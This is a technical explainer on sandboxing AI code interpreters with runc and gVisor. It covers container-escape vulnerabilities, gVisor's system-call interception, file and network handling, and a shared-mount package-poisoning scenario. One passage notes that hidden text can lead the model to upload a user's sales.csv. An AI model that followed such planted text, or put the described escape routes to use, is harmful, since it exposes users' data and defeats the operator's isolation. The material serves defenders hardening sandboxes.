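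Docker ran into both problems when it tried to block Copy Fail. Its developers changed the default filter to refuse the type of socket that the attack needed. But programs can also create sockets through an older call, `socketcall`, which keeps the details in memory where the filter can't read them. So Docker blocked `socketcall` completely in version 29.4.2, and many 32-bit programs lost their network connections.

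Version 29.4.3 restored the call and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security systems that check an operation inside the kernel, whichever call requested it. On a node that uses neither, containers can still use the older route. Another type of socket, which containers could use to contact virtual machines on the host, had the same gap. According to its release notes, Docker closed that gap in September 2026, again with AppArmor and SELinux rules.

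Even a perfect system call filter has to allow programs to read, write and use memory, and the kernel code that handles those calls has bugs too. Dirty Cow, a flaw disclosed in 2016, was in kernel code that practically every program relies on to copy pages of memory.

### Bugs in runc

Code can also get out of a container when the kernel works correctly but the runtime has set up the restrictions wrongly. runc normally runs as root on the host, and it has to prepare a file tree whose contents come from the container image. If someone else made the image, links inside it can point runc's privileged operations at the wrong file. These are the main vulnerabilities since 2024:

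| Disclosed | Vulnerability and severity out of 10 | What failed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | CVE-2024-21626, 8.6 | runc left a reference to a host directory open when it started the container | The host's files |
| November 2025 | CVE-2025-31133, 7.3 | The step that hides sensitive kernel files could make one writable | Settings of the host kernel |
| November 2025 | CVE-2025-52565, 7.3 | The step that sets up the container's terminal had a similar flaw | Settings of the host kernel |
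| November 2025 | CVE-2025-52881, 7.3 | runc could write its own settings to the wrong kernel file | Settings of the host kernel, and AppArmor and SELinux protection |
| June 2026 | CVE-2026-41579, 3.3 | runc followed a link in the image while preparing device files | A few specific file names on the host |

Aleksa Sarai, who helps maintain runc, gave only two general workarounds for the 2024 flaw short of updating (Sarai, 2024, in *runc*). These were to run only trusted images and never to use `runc exec`, the command that starts a new process in a running container. The second restriction affects the design of a code interpreter, because a provider that starts each bash command from outside the container normally relies on `runc exec`. The command server described in the previous section runs inside the container and doesn't need it.

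The 2025 flaws are less of a threat to a service that uses its own image. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that an attacker has to influence how the container starts, through an untrusted image or custom mounts, which are extra files or directories attached to the container. Code that a model writes in a running session can't do that, because it runs after the container has started. Services that let customers upload images, or that build images from customers' instructions, are exposed.

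User namespaces and ordinary accounts block the first two of the 2025 flaws. For the third, Sarai recommends running runc itself without root privileges, because neither AppArmor nor SELinux can stop the full attack. Switching to another runtime would not have helped much, since crun and youki had similar flaws. The developers of LXC, an older container system, consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure, so they don't treat escapes from such containers as security bugs.

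The 2026 flaw was much milder. It let a malicious image delete files with one particular name on the host or create a fixed set of mostly harmless links (Sarai, 2026, *CVE-2026-41579*). Docker's way of preparing images prevented the attack, but containerd's did not, so Kubernetes nodes that ran untrusted images with containerd and runc needed the update.

Other parts of the runtime software can also fail. In June 2026 Docker fixed a bug in its image builder that let a specially written build request turn off seccomp and AppArmor for the container doing the build. The limits on the container's capabilities still applied.

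### When the configuration removes the protection

Some containers are open to the host because someone configured them that way. The usual example is privileged mode, which gives a container every capability and access to the host's devices. It also turns off seccomp, and Kubernetes doesn't let an operator turn it back on for a privileged container.

Developers sometimes turn on privileged mode while trying to improve security. shayon.dev describes teams that need CAP_SYS_ADMIN to set up a second, inner sandbox for each job. They use privileged mode to get that one capability, and the result may be weaker than the ordinary container they started with. Granting only CAP_SYS_ADMIN is safer, although that capability is itself very broad.

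Sharing a host directory with the container can be just as dangerous. If a provider shares a whole directory so that the code can read sales.csv, the code can also read everything else in it that the file permissions allow. Sharing the socket that programs use to control Docker is the worst choice, because code that can use it can start new containers with any settings. Kernel and runc updates won't fix these problems, so the provider has to check the configuration of every sandbox before it starts.

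## How gVisor intercepts and answers system calls

gVisor puts a second kernel between the model's code and the host kernel. When the code opens a file, starts a process or asks for memory, a program called the Sentry answers the request, so the code has no direct access to the host kernel's own version of that function. The Sentry is a reimplementation of Linux in the programming language Go, with its own process table, memory management, file systems, signals and network stack. On the host it runs as an ordinary process with very few rights.

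A Kubernetes node starts gVisor through runsc, a replacement for runc that accepts the same kind of configuration and container image. runc sets up restrictions and exits, but runsc starts a Sentry that runs for as long as the sandbox does. runsc also starts a Gofer, a helper process that gives the Sentry access to permitted files.

In an ordinary container, the command `dmesg`, which prints the kernel's log, usually fails with a permission error. Under gVisor, it prints a short fake log that the Sentry generates for each request, with lines such as "Committing treasure map to memory".

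### Origin and governance

Google developed gVisor to make containers safer for its own cloud products and released it as open source in 2018. *gVisor is being donated to CNCF* (Perot and Chen, 2026) announced on 2 October 2026 that Google was giving the project, its name and its trademarks to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes and containerd. On 5 November, *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026) listed gVisor among the projects accepted at the foundation's entry level, confusingly named "Sandbox".

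Ant Group, Modal and Tines have committed to providing long-term maintainers. Google's internal tests will stop blocking outside contributions, and the project plans to move to voting by organisation so that Google can't decide matters alone.

Google, Ant Group and Modal run gVisor on Linux kernels with patches that make it much faster. Perot and Chen report that the Linux maintainers refused these patches because gVisor belonged entirely to Google, which left everyone else with a slower version. They also suspect that Google's control discouraged other large cloud companies from selling gVisor as a service. The donation removes both objections, but the maintainers can still refuse the patches.

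### Two system calls traced

The simplest case is `getpid`, which returns the calling process's ID. The Sentry keeps a table of the processes in the sandbox, so when the Jupyter kernel calls `getpid`, the Sentry looks up the ID there and returns it without making a system call to the host. These IDs are valid only inside the sandbox. An administrator who lists the node's processes will see gVisor's own processes, but not the Python or pip processes running in the sandbox.

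A read from a pipe takes more work. Suppose the model runs this command to look at the top of the sales file:

```
!cat sales.csv | head -5
```

The shell starts `cat` and `head` and connects them with a pipe, which carries the output of `cat` to `head`. If `head` tries to read before `cat` has written anything, it has to wait. The Sentry handles the read itself because the pipe exists only in its memory. But it may need to put one of its own threads to sleep until data arrives, and only the host can do that. In that case, the Go runtime, the support code built into every Go program, makes a `futex` call, which Linux programs use to wait for and wake one another. When `cat` writes, the Sentry wakes the waiting thread and copies the bytes to `head`.

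The program in the sandbox called `read`, but the host received a `futex` call. One system call in the sandbox can lead to zero, one or several host calls, and the Sentry sets their arguments. Reading a file on the node's disk can lead to a `read` on the host, but the Sentry makes its own call instead of forwarding the program's.

### How Systrap catches a system call

When a program makes a system call, the processor normally switches straight to the host kernel, so gVisor uses a component called a platform to redirect the call. The default platform, Systrap, uses the seccomp feature described in the previous section to trap every call that the sandboxed code makes, whereas a container's seccomp filter lets most calls through.

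Sandboxed code runs in host threads called stub threads. According to gVisor's *package systrap*, each separate address space (the memory that one process can use) gets a child process on the host. Before any untrusted code runs in a stub thread, Systrap installs the seccomp filter, a signal handler and a stack for the handler that the thread shares with the Sentry. A call to `getpid` then goes through these steps:

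1. Python puts 39, the number for `getpid`, in a processor register and executes the `syscall` instruction.
2. The host kernel runs the seccomp filter. The filter's answer is "trap", so the kernel doesn't carry out `getpid`. It sends the thread a SIGSYS signal instead.
3. To deliver the signal, the kernel saves the thread's registers in a block of memory called a signal frame. It then starts gVisor's handler in the same thread.
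4. The handler fills in a request in the shared memory and notifies the Sentry.
5. The Sentry reads the call's number and arguments, finds the answer, and writes it into the saved register where Python expects the result.
6. The Sentry wakes the thread. The handler returns, the kernel restores the registers from the signal frame, and Python continues with the answer.

Step 5 works because the signal frame is on the shared stack. According to gVisor's *The systrap platform*, the Sentry can read and change the saved registers, so it can deliver a result without further help from the host. While waiting for the next request, the Sentry repeatedly checks a value in the shared memory.

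The same handler also runs when a program divides by zero, executes an invalid instruction or accesses unmapped memory. In these cases the host sends a different signal, and the Sentry determines how a Linux kernel would respond.

The handler runs inside the untrusted program's own process, so the Sentry can't trust the shared memory any more than it trusts the arguments of a system call. A malicious program may write a false request there, and the Sentry has to check it like any other. With that check, a false request can't get the program anything the Sentry would refuse in an ordinary system call.

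### Replacing two instructions with a jump

Running the filter and building a signal frame takes time on every call. On x86 processors, Systrap can often avoid both. Programs for these processors usually make a system call with two consecutive instructions. The first, `mov`, loads the call's number and takes 5 bytes. The second, `syscall`, takes 2. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, describes how gVisor replaces the pair with one 7-byte jump while the program is running. For `getpid` the bytes change like this, where `xx` depends on the entry in gVisor's table:

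```
before   b8 27 00 00 00         mov $39, %eax
         0f 05                  syscall

after    ff 24 25 xx xx 06 xx   jmp to the address in a table entry
```

The program's first call goes through the signal handler as before. The handler detects the pair of instructions and reports to the Sentry that they can be replaced with a jump. From then on, the jump leads to a trampoline, a short piece of code that fills in the shared memory and notifies the Sentry in place of the handler. The host kernel runs no filter for this call and sends no signal.

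Each replaced pair has its own trampoline, which contains the system call number and the return address. A normal function call would save the return address on the program's stack, but writing there could damage the program's data. The table has to be in the lowest 2 GB of the program's memory, because the jump has only four bytes for the address.

Replacing the two instructions can cause a problem in programs with several threads. Suppose thread A has executed `mov` but not `syscall` when gVisor replaces both with a jump on behalf of thread B. Thread A continues at the sixth byte, where `syscall` used to begin, which is now in the middle of the jump. According to gVisor's *package usertrap*, gVisor places the table at an address that makes the sixth byte 06, which isn't a valid instruction. Thread A therefore causes a fault, and the Sentry sends it back to the start of the jump.

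The replacement only improves speed. The seccomp filter stays in place, so a program that makes a system call with different instructions still triggers the trap. When Bogomolov wrote, there was no equivalent for ARM processors, so every call on them used the signal.

### The KVM and ptrace platforms

KVM is the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. On gVisor's KVM platform, the Sentry acts both as the kernel inside a virtual machine and as the program that manages the machine from outside. The sandboxed code runs in the processor's least privileged mode, and the processor's virtualization features pass the code's system calls to the Sentry. The virtual machine has no second copy of Linux and no emulated disk or network card, so the sandbox is still much closer to a process than to a full virtual machine.

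ptrace is Linux's debugging interface. The older ptrace platform used an option that stops a process at each system call and hands control to the Sentry. It worked almost anywhere but was slow, because the host had to switch between the two processes for every call. Systrap still uses ptrace to set up its threads, but not to handle their calls.

| Platform | How it catches system calls | Where it works best | Status |
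|---|---|---|---|
| Systrap | A seccomp trap and a signal, or a jump | Inside a virtual machine, or where virtualization isn't available | Default since mid-2023 |
| KVM | The processor's virtualization features | Directly on a physical machine | Supported |
| ptrace | The debugging interface stops the process | Nowhere that Systrap also works | No longer supported |

Kubernetes nodes are usually virtual machines, so using KVM on them requires nested virtualization, or running one virtual machine inside another. Some clouds and processors don't support this, and where they do, gVisor's *Platform Guide* says that Systrap is often faster. An operator can switch platforms without changing the containers, but the choice affects security because each platform depends on different parts of the host kernel.

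### One file for the sandbox's memory

The memory that sandboxed programs use also comes from the host, but the Sentry allocates it among them. It does this with a memory file, which exists only in the host's memory.

Suppose pandas needs 200 MB for the sales table. Python requests it with a system call, and the Sentry records a range of addresses as in use but doesn't supply any memory yet. When Python first writes to the range, the processor raises a page fault. Under Systrap, the fault reaches the Sentry as a signal, by almost the same route as a system call. The Sentry picks an unused part of the memory file and has the host map it into Python's address space at the right place. This operation, which the Platform Guide calls `MapFile`, takes an address, a file, a range within the file and the kind of access to allow. Python then repeats the write, which succeeds.

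The Sentry can map the same parts of the file into its own memory. When Python reads sales.csv, the Sentry can copy the data directly to where Python will look for it.

The file also makes memory easy to share between programs. On Linux, a process normally starts another program by first duplicating itself. When the Jupyter kernel does this to run a shell, the Sentry lets both processes use the same parts of the file instead of copying the whole sales table. It copies a piece only when one of the processes changes it, a technique called copy-on-write.

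When Python no longer needs the table, the Sentry can return the memory to the host for other sandboxes. This lets gVisor fit more idle sessions on one node than virtual machines, which typically reserve their memory when they start. gVisor can also save a running sandbox, including its memory, and restore it later on another machine.

The Sentry manages the memory file itself, so the separation between programs in a sandbox depends on the Sentry's records being right. If it wrongly marks part of the file as free, it may give the same memory to two programs. Each sandbox has its own memory file, so such a mistake doesn't by itself expose another customer's data.

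### The two-layer security argument

The previous section showed that one bug in the host kernel can be enough to escape from an ordinary container. gVisor's developers argue that an attacker needs more than one flaw to escape from gVisor. The argument runs as follows:

1. The host never carries out a system call from the sandboxed code. The Sentry answers every call with its own code, which is unlikely to contain the same bugs as Linux.
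2. The Sentry is written in a memory-safe language, so it lacks most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in kernels written in C.
3. The Sentry is itself confined by seccomp and namespaces, so an attacker who takes control of it still can't do much on the host.
4. An escape therefore normally needs two flaws, one in the Sentry and one in the part of the host that the Sentry can still reach.

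Following this reasoning, gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* counts an attack as an escape only if it gets through both layers, and classes taking over the Sentry alone as a "notable bug". The conclusion that an escape takes two steps is broadly right, but each premise has exceptions, and at least one recent flaw didn't need both steps.

### Does anything reach the host directly?

gVisor never passes a sandboxed program's system calls on to the host, so the program can't use a Linux feature unless the Sentry implements it. Some older sandboxes inspect each call and then let the host carry it out. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that a program with two threads can exploit this by asking to open a harmless file, waiting for the sandbox to approve the name, and changing the name in memory before the host reads it. This trick fails under gVisor because the host never receives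 the request.

The rule also stops many known attacks. To exploit Dirty Cow, the 2016 flaw in the kernel's copy-on-write code, a program must open a certain file under `/proc` or make a certain ptrace call, and the Sentry answers both itself. *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (Voznika, 2020) discusses CVE-2020-14386, a flaw in Linux's networking code that made container escapes possible. gVisor wasn't vulnerable to it, and Google Cloud reported that customers of its gVisor-based products were unaffected.

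A program can also affect the host kernel without making a system call. The sandboxed code runs directly on the processor, and the host still has to handle the faults and interrupts it causes. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw called POPSS that an attacker could exploit by executing ordinary instructions in the right order. The exploit needed no particular system call or file, so intercepting calls gave no protection. The Xen hypervisor had a similar problem.

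Each platform also adds some host code that untrusted programs can reach. Under Systrap, every trapped call makes the host run a seccomp filter, build a signal frame and later restore the registers from it. The sandboxed program controls when this happens and what is in many of the registers. A bug in this host code could let an attacker bypass the Sentry. gVisor needs these functions, though Linux has used them for many years and they are small compared with the whole kernel.

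The KVM platform depends on a more complicated part of the host. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes Januscape, a flaw in KVM's memory code that let code in a virtual machine take over the host. Researcher Hyunwoo Kim demonstrated it in 2026. Most systems never run the faulty code, which dates from 2010, but systems that use nested virtualization do. It isn't clear that sandboxed code could have exploited Januscape through gVisor, because the Sentry, not the sandboxed code, manages the memory tables inside the virtual machine. Even so, an operator who chooses KVM for its speed also has to keep up with KVM's bugs.

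Some options weaken the rule on purpose. Host networking, for example, lets the sandbox use the host's network code for speed. An operator has to turn it on, and gVisor's reporting policy doesn't count an escape through that code as a gVisor flaw in that case.

### What Go prevents and what it doesn't

Many kernel exploits rely on memory errors. A buffer overflow writes past the end of a block of memory, and a use-after-free keeps using a block after the program has freed it. Go checks the bounds of every array and frees an object only when nothing refers to it. According to gVisor's 2019 article on its design, this eliminates both kinds of error.

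These checks cover only ordinary Go code. Go's `unsafe` package lets a program bypass them, and the Sentry, as a kernel, has to use it to make raw system calls, share memory with untrusted threads and edit their saved registers. Another gVisor package, `gohacks`, consists of what gVisor describes as "utilities for subverting the Go compiler". The developers keep unsafe code in files whose names end in `unsafe.go`, so that reviewers can find it. They also restrict outside libraries and ban CGo, which would let the Sentry include C code. In the July 2025 version of Systrap's main package, 7 of the 26 source files contain unsafe code. That share is probably well above that of the Sentry as a whole, because Systrap deals with the host's lowest-level features, but Systrap's code also handles every request from an attacker.

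Ordinary Go code can also contain logic errors, and in a kernel these can have the same effect as a memory error. stack.watch's *Google Gvisor* lists an example, CVE-2026-95702, published on 9 October 2026. An attacker in the sandbox could use an overlay, a file system that stores changes separately from the original files, to make the Sentry free a memory file twice. This caused a use-after-free that let the attacker run code in the Sentry itself. Go keeps track of its own objects, but the Sentry has to keep its own records of the memory file, and Go can't detect errors in those records.

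The same kind of mistake had occurred in 2018, when the Sentry miscounted the users of a block of shared memory. Attackers could exploit the bug to overwrite the memory of root processes in the same sandbox, but not to escape the sandbox. Go makes such bugs rarer, but it hasn't eliminated use-after-free errors, contrary to the 2019 article.

Other logic errors don't involve memory. For example, the Sentry might check a file's permissions wrongly and let an ordinary account act as root inside the sandbox. Under gVisor's policy, such bugs don't normally get a vulnerability number, because the attacker is still in the sandbox. That is reasonable for a service that gives each customer a separate sandbox. But a provider that protects its command server by running it under a separate account, as described earlier, relies on these permission checks and may get no public warning of a bug in them.

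The amount of code that could contain such errors is growing. In 2019 the Sentry implemented 237 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls, and its developers argued that "there are no bugs in unwritten code". In September 2026, the gVisor project announced support for systemd, the program that manages services on most full Linux systems. This support required several major new kernel features. Each addition lets more software run but also gives attackers more code to examine. The developers continuously test the Sentry with random inputs (fuzzing), which finds some bugs before attackers do.

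### How the host confines the Sentry

runsc usually needs root privileges to set up the sandbox's network. It then restarts itself without them, before any untrusted code runs. The Sentry ends up in its own user namespace with minimal capabilities, and in a mount namespace that contains no files. A strict seccomp filter forbids it to start programs, and in the default networking mode it can't create sockets or make outside connections through the host either. Sandboxed programs can still do all these things, because the Sentry has its own code for them.

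A seccomp filter can't be tight enough for a code interpreter, because the interpreter may run any program. The Sentry is a single program, and its developers know which host calls it makes, so they can allow those and block the rest. In 2019 the list of allowed calls had 53 entries, plus 15 for networking. If the Sentry tried any other call, the host would kill the sandbox.

These numbers are now old, and there is no single list of allowed calls. *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) explains that the Sentry builds its filter at startup based on the platform and options. Host networking, performance profiling and GPU access each require a looser filter. The filter can also check a call's arguments, for example to allow an operation only on certain open files. Two services that use gVisor may therefore confine the Sentry quite differently.

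An attacker who controls the Sentry can read and change everything in that sandbox, including the user's files and the output that goes back to the model. To get out of the sandbox, the attacker needs a bug in one of the permitted host calls. Copy Fail wouldn't have worked in the default configuration, because it needed a new socket. But `futex`, which the Sentry uses more than any other host call, had a serious flaw in 2014 that people used to gain root on Android phones.

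Few Linux bugs can be reached from the Sentry, but the second layer depends on the host's updates. Cybernews quotes the security company Depthfirst as saying that major Linux distributions are well behind in delivering kernel fixes. The first layer also depends on updates. After a Sentry flaw is published, the host's restrictions are a sandbox's main protection until the provider updates gVisor. Updating gVisor is easier than updating the host kernel, because new sandboxes can use the new version of runsc immediately, without a node restart, although running sessions keep the old one.

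The confinement itself has had flaws. Before August 2018, the filter allowed `renameat`, which attackers could use to rename files on the host. Another flaw, published in March 2025, let unprivileged users open restricted files because runsc briefly ran with more rights than it should have during startup.

gVisor's developers say that an escape "usually" needs several exploits, but a flaw in the Gofer made an escape possible without any bug in the Sentry or the permitted host calls. The Gofer has more access to the host than the Sentry does because it has to supply files. According to stack.watch, a bug published in September 2026 as CVE-2026-96812 let an attacker include a special device file in a container image. When code in the sandbox opened the file, the Gofer opened the real device on the host, and the attacker could use it to run code there as root. The attack required control over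 the image and a host with that device enabled, so a service that builds its own images was much safer than one that accepts them from customers.

### What gVisor does not address

gVisor can't protect a sandbox from mistakes that other software makes before the sandbox starts. On a Kubernetes node, containerd reads the pod's configuration, prepares its files and devices, and then runs runsc. A bug in containerd could make it start the pod without gVisor at all. In 2026 Google Cloud warned its Kubernetes customers about several containerd flaws. One let an attacker add host directories and devices to a container as containerd restored it from a saved state. Another let an attacker read files on the host through the command that displays a container's logs. containerd processes some of these settings on the host before it calls gVisor, so the Sentry has no chance to reject them. If a malicious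 setting gives the sandbox a host directory, gVisor treats the directory as permitted.

gVisor also permits any access that the operator grants by mistake. The reporting policy gives the example of Docker's control socket, which code can use to start a container outside gVisor. Both layers still work correctly in this case, and the project doesn't count it as a vulnerability. A company that sells a gVisor-based service may still have to count it as one, because its customers didn't choose the configuration. The policy therefore advises researchers to work out whether a problem lies in gVisor or in one company's setup before they report it.

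The same limit applies when hidden text leads the model to upload sales.csv, because the Sentry can't distinguish this upload from one the user wanted. gVisor can send a monitoring system reports of what sandboxed programs are doing, which may help the provider notice an attack, but someone still has to decide which behaviour is suspicious.

gVisor also leaves limits on memory and processor time to the host's cgroups, and defences against attacks that exploit the processor's hardware to the host and its manufacturer. Without a memory limit on the sandbox, the Sentry will keep asking the host for more, one part of the memory file at a time.

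## How gVisor handles files, network traffic and GPUs

The Sentry can handle `getpid` using its own records, but sales.csv is on a disk, the holiday page is on another organisation's server, and a GPU is separate hardware. gVisor has to go through the host to give sandboxed code access to any of these. By default, it limits the Sentry to files the Gofer makes available, a short list of host system calls, and packets sent through a virtual Ethernet device. An operator can loosen these limits for speed or extra features, and gVisor's developers loosened the file limits in 2023.

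### Opening sales.csv through the Gofer

Google built the Gofer for its internal services, which needed files from remote storage. Reading that storage requires credentials, and gVisor's design assumes that an attacker may take over the Sentry, so Google kept the credentials in the Gofer, a separate process outside the sandbox. According to gVisor (2023), the open-source version used the same arrangement for files on the local disk. Each sandbox has one Sentry, and each container in it has its own Gofer.

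The arrangement relies on file descriptors, the numbers a process uses to refer to its open files. One process can pass an open file to another, which can then read it without having the right to open it. Suppose the provider stores the user's uploads in a directory on the host and attaches it to the sandbox as `/data`. An attached host directory like this is a bind mount. In the original design, opening `/data/sales.csv` takes these steps:

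1. Python makes a system call to open the file, and the Sentry intercepts it.
2. The Sentry sends the Gofer a `Walk` request containing the path below `/data`.
3. The Gofer follows the path one name at a time and returns a handle for each directory or file it finds.
4. The Sentry sends an `OpenAt` request with the handle for sales.csv and the kind of access it needs, in this case reading.
5. The Gofer opens the file on the host and passes the file descriptor to the Sentry.
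6. The Sentry keeps this descriptor and gives Python a different number that is valid only inside the sandbox.

When pandas reads the table, the Sentry reads the host's file directly. The Gofer controls which files the sandbox can open, but it doesn't have to handle every read.

The protocol for these requests, described in gVisor's *lisafs* (2025), requires the Gofer to treat the Sentry as possibly malicious. For example, code in the sandbox could replace `sales.csv` with a symbolic link to `/etc/shadow`, where Linux stores password hashes. If the Gofer followed that link on the host, it could return the node's password file. Instead, the Gofer stops at the link. The Sentry reads where the link points and looks for that path among the sandbox's files, so the code gets at most the container's own `/etc/shadow`. The Gofer also blocks renames while it looks up a path, so a second thread can't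 swap in a different directory partway through.

These precautions didn't prevent the device-file flaw described in the previous section, because the Gofer found that file at a legitimate path.

### Directfs: letting the Sentry open files

Importing pandas opens hundreds of files, and every request to the Gofer requires switching between two processes. Directfs, the default since 2023, avoids most of these switches. When the sandbox starts, the Gofer opens the top directory of each mount and passes the file descriptors to the Sentry. The Sentry then opens files below those directories with its own host calls, which replaces steps 2 to 5.

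In gVisor's tests, directfs more than doubled the speed of looking up a file's details. It also cut the running time of more realistic workloads by 12% and the time to load Ruby, a programming language, by 17%.

In exchange, the Sentry's seccomp filter has to allow host calls that open files and create directories. The Sentry also needs the same privileges as the Gofer, including two capabilities that override file permissions. The filter still rejects any attempt to open a file by following a symbolic link, and the Sentry can't reach the host's `/proc` or go above the top directory of a mount.

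An attacker who controls the Sentry could already request any file in those mounts from the Gofer, so directfs doesn't expose more of the user's data. But it lets the attacker call the host's file-system code directly and look for bugs in it. gVisor's developers wrote in 2023 that they had bypassed the Gofer "without compromising security". gVisor's current *Filesystem* guide is more accurate because it lists stricter filters and fewer capabilities as benefits of turning directfs off. For a public code interpreter that mostly does calculations, slower file access could be a reasonable tradeoff for that extra protection.

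### Keeping temporary writes in the sandbox

`pip install statsforecast` writes many files into the container's root file system, the tree of files that comes from its image. Other sandboxes use the same image, so the installation must not change the image itself. Ordinary containers protect the image with an overlay, which combines a read-only lower layer from the image with an upper layer that holds the container's changes. gVisor used to keep both layers on the host, so creating a directory or renaming a file required a host call.

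The upper layer is deleted with the container, so the host doesn't need to track every file in it. gVisor therefore moved that layer into the Sentry (Ranjan, *Rootfs Overlay*, 2023). The Sentry keeps the directory tree in memory and stores the contents of all new and changed files in one file on the host's disk. If the contents were also kept in memory, a large installation could reach the sandbox's memory limit. The host file is in the container's own root directory, where Kubernetes can count it towards the pod's disk limit, but the sandboxed code can't see it.

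A stress test that creates and modifies large numbers of files took 262.79 seconds before the change and 3.18 seconds after. In a more typical test, compiling a C++ library, the overlay halved the time gVisor added.

The overlay also reduces the sandbox's contact with the host's file-system code, since creating a thousand files in the sandbox only makes one host file larger. But the Sentry has to manage those files instead, and the use-after-free flaw from October 2026 involved an overlay.

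Because of the overlay, a `chart.png` that the model saves in the root file system does not appear as a separate file on the host. The provider has to fetch it through a server inside the sandbox or have the model save it to a bind mount.

An operator can also package the image as EROFS, a read-only file-system format. The Sentry maps the whole image file into its memory and reads from it without making host calls. If no other mounts in the sandbox need a Gofer, gVisor can run without one, which leaves one fewer process to attack.

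Google's Cloud Run sandboxes, a service for running untrusted code that entered public preview in July 2026, use a similar arrangement. According to @IT's *ミリ秒起動・追加コストゼロでAI生成コードを隔離実行 「Cloud Run sandboxes」公開* (2026), the code can read the surrounding container's files but not change them, and its writes go to a temporary overlay in memory. The service discards these writes when the sandbox ends unless the developer exports them.

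### Why a shared writable mount defeats isolation

The default overlay covers only the root file system. Changes to a bind mount reach the host and remain after the sandbox ends. A user needs this to keep the results in `/data`, but it is dangerous if another customer's sandbox can use the same directory.

Suppose a provider speeds up installations by attaching one writable directory of downloaded packages to every sandbox. One customer's code replaces the stored copy of statsforecast with a version that also uploads every CSV file it can find. When another customer's model installs statsforecast from that directory, the altered package runs in that customer's sandbox and can read sales.csv.

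Both Sentries correctly applied the operator's settings, so the attacker hasn't escaped the sandbox. Replacing gVisor with runc or a virtual machine would make no difference, because the operator would still be sharing the directory between the two customers.

The provider can avoid this by giving each customer a separate directory, or by making the shared one read-only and updating it from outside. It can also set `--overlay2=all:memory`, which puts an in-memory overlay on every mount so that no sandbox's writes reach the host. Customers then lose any results they meant to keep in `/data`, and the files they write use up the sandbox's memory.

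By default, gVisor keeps checking shared directories (bind mounts) for changes made by other software on the host. An operator can turn off these checks for speed by declaring a mount exclusive to one sandbox. This suits a dataset that never changes, but if other software modifies the files, the sandbox may read outdated data from its cache or corrupt the files.

Even a directory that only one customer uses depends on code outside the sandbox. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that storage drivers, which connect disks and remote storage to pods, may have privileged access to the node. An attacker who exploits one can compromise the whole node.

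A provider that keeps uploads in remote storage can instead build a custom Gofer to fetch them. This restores the Gofer's original purpose by letting the storage credentials stay outside the Sentry.

### Following a web request

When the third line of the sales example requests the holiday page, Python first needs a socket, one end of a network connection. In an ordinary container, the host kernel creates the socket and runs the connection, but in gVisor the Sentry does both with netstack, its own implementation of the TCP/IP internet protocols. Netstack opens the connection, divides the request into packets and tracks which ones have arrived.

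The packets then leave the sandbox through a host socket. gVisor's *Networking Guide* explains that the Sentry can't open host sockets, but it starts with one already open. This socket carries complete packets to and from a virtual Ethernet device, which connects the sandbox to the host like a network cable. The host forwards the packets if its rules permit their destination. The reply returns by the same route, and netstack reassembles it for Python.

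runsc copies the device's addresses and routes into netstack, so programs see the same network settings as they would in an ordinary container. Traffic between programs in the same sandbox stays inside the Sentry if it uses the loopback address, 127.0.0.1. A server in the sandbox can therefore exchange messages with the Jupyter kernel without sending them through the host's network code.

Gudger (2020) explains in *gVisor Networking Security* that gVisor has its own network stack, Netstack, to limit its exposure to Linux's networking code. That code was then about 1.1 million lines long and supported over 150 options for the most common types of socket. Netstack needs at most three host system calls to read and write packets. The host still has to process those packets, but Gudger expected the code that does this to be robust because it already handles traffic from the whole internet.

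A flaw disclosed in October 2026 weakens this argument. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes how Paulos Yibelo, a security researcher, escaped from a small virtual machine through the host's IPv4 code. Linux lets a local sender attach instructions for calculating a packet's checksum later. Yibelo used them to make the host overwrite part of a header it had already checked. Packets from the internet don't carry these instructions, so years of hostile traffic hadn't tested this case. The attack used a network device made for virtual machines, so it doesn't show that gVisor was vulnerable, but it does show that a host's packet code can contain serious bugs that only local senders can reach.

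An attacker who takes over the Sentry can write any packet to the open socket, including one with a false source address. The network rules therefore have to be enforced on the host, where the Sentry can't change them.

### Host networking and other network modes

Host networking mode is faster because the Sentry creates host sockets and uses Linux's TCP/IP code instead of netstack. In 2020, netstack downloaded at about 17 gigabits per second, compared with 42 for Linux, though both figures are old. But the Sentry's filter has to allow extra host calls in this mode, and Gudger warns that some of them create new file descriptors, which makes attacks through files possible.

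According to a reply in *Gvisor and network=host*, a thread on gVisor's mailing list, sandboxed code may be able to exploit a Linux bug in one of the added calls, while protection against other Linux bugs stays about the same. gVisor's *Production guide* suggests the mode only for "semi-trusted" applications that need the best possible network performance. A code interpreter runs untrusted code and usually downloads small files, so it should keep netstack.

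The mode is easy to confuse with the Kubernetes setting `hostNetwork`, which gives a pod the node's network addresses. gVisor's option determines whether gVisor or the host kernel handles the connections.

An operator can also turn off external networking and leave only the loopback address. The Jupyter kernel still works, but the provider can't reach a server in the sandbox over the network, so it needs another way to send code in.

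gVisor's *Networking* describes an experimental mode in which the Sentry passes its packets to a separate proxy process that decides what to forward. If the proxy isn't running when the sandbox starts, gVisor refuses to create the sandbox, so a crashed proxy doesn't result in an unfiltered connection. However, the proxy handles only the main network device, and traffic on any others bypasses it.

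gVisor can limit the speed of outgoing traffic too. The operator sets a steady rate *r* and a burst allowance *b*, and in any period of *t* seconds the sandbox can send at most

*b* + *r* × *t* bytes

With a rate limit of 12.5 million bytes per second and a burst of about 1 million bytes, a sandbox could still send out a 5-million-byte sales.csv in about a third of a second. The limit can stop one sandbox from using the node's whole connection, but it does little to prevent data theft. The Sentry enforces the limit, so an attacker who controls the Sentry can bypass it.

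### GPUs and TPUs

Most spreadsheet analysis doesn't need a GPU, but a model may need one to train a neural network. The GPU's driver runs in the host kernel, and gVisor doesn't have its own version. It uses nvproxy, a part of the Sentry that relays commands to NVIDIA's driver on the host. An operator has to turn it on with the `--nvproxy` option.

Programs control a GPU by opening device files and sending commands through the `ioctl` system call. As gVisor's *GPU Support* explains, the Sentry copies the command's parameters from the program's memory into its own and makes a new `ioctl` call to the host driver. Some parameters are memory addresses or file descriptors that are valid only inside the sandbox, so the Sentry translates them before making the new call.

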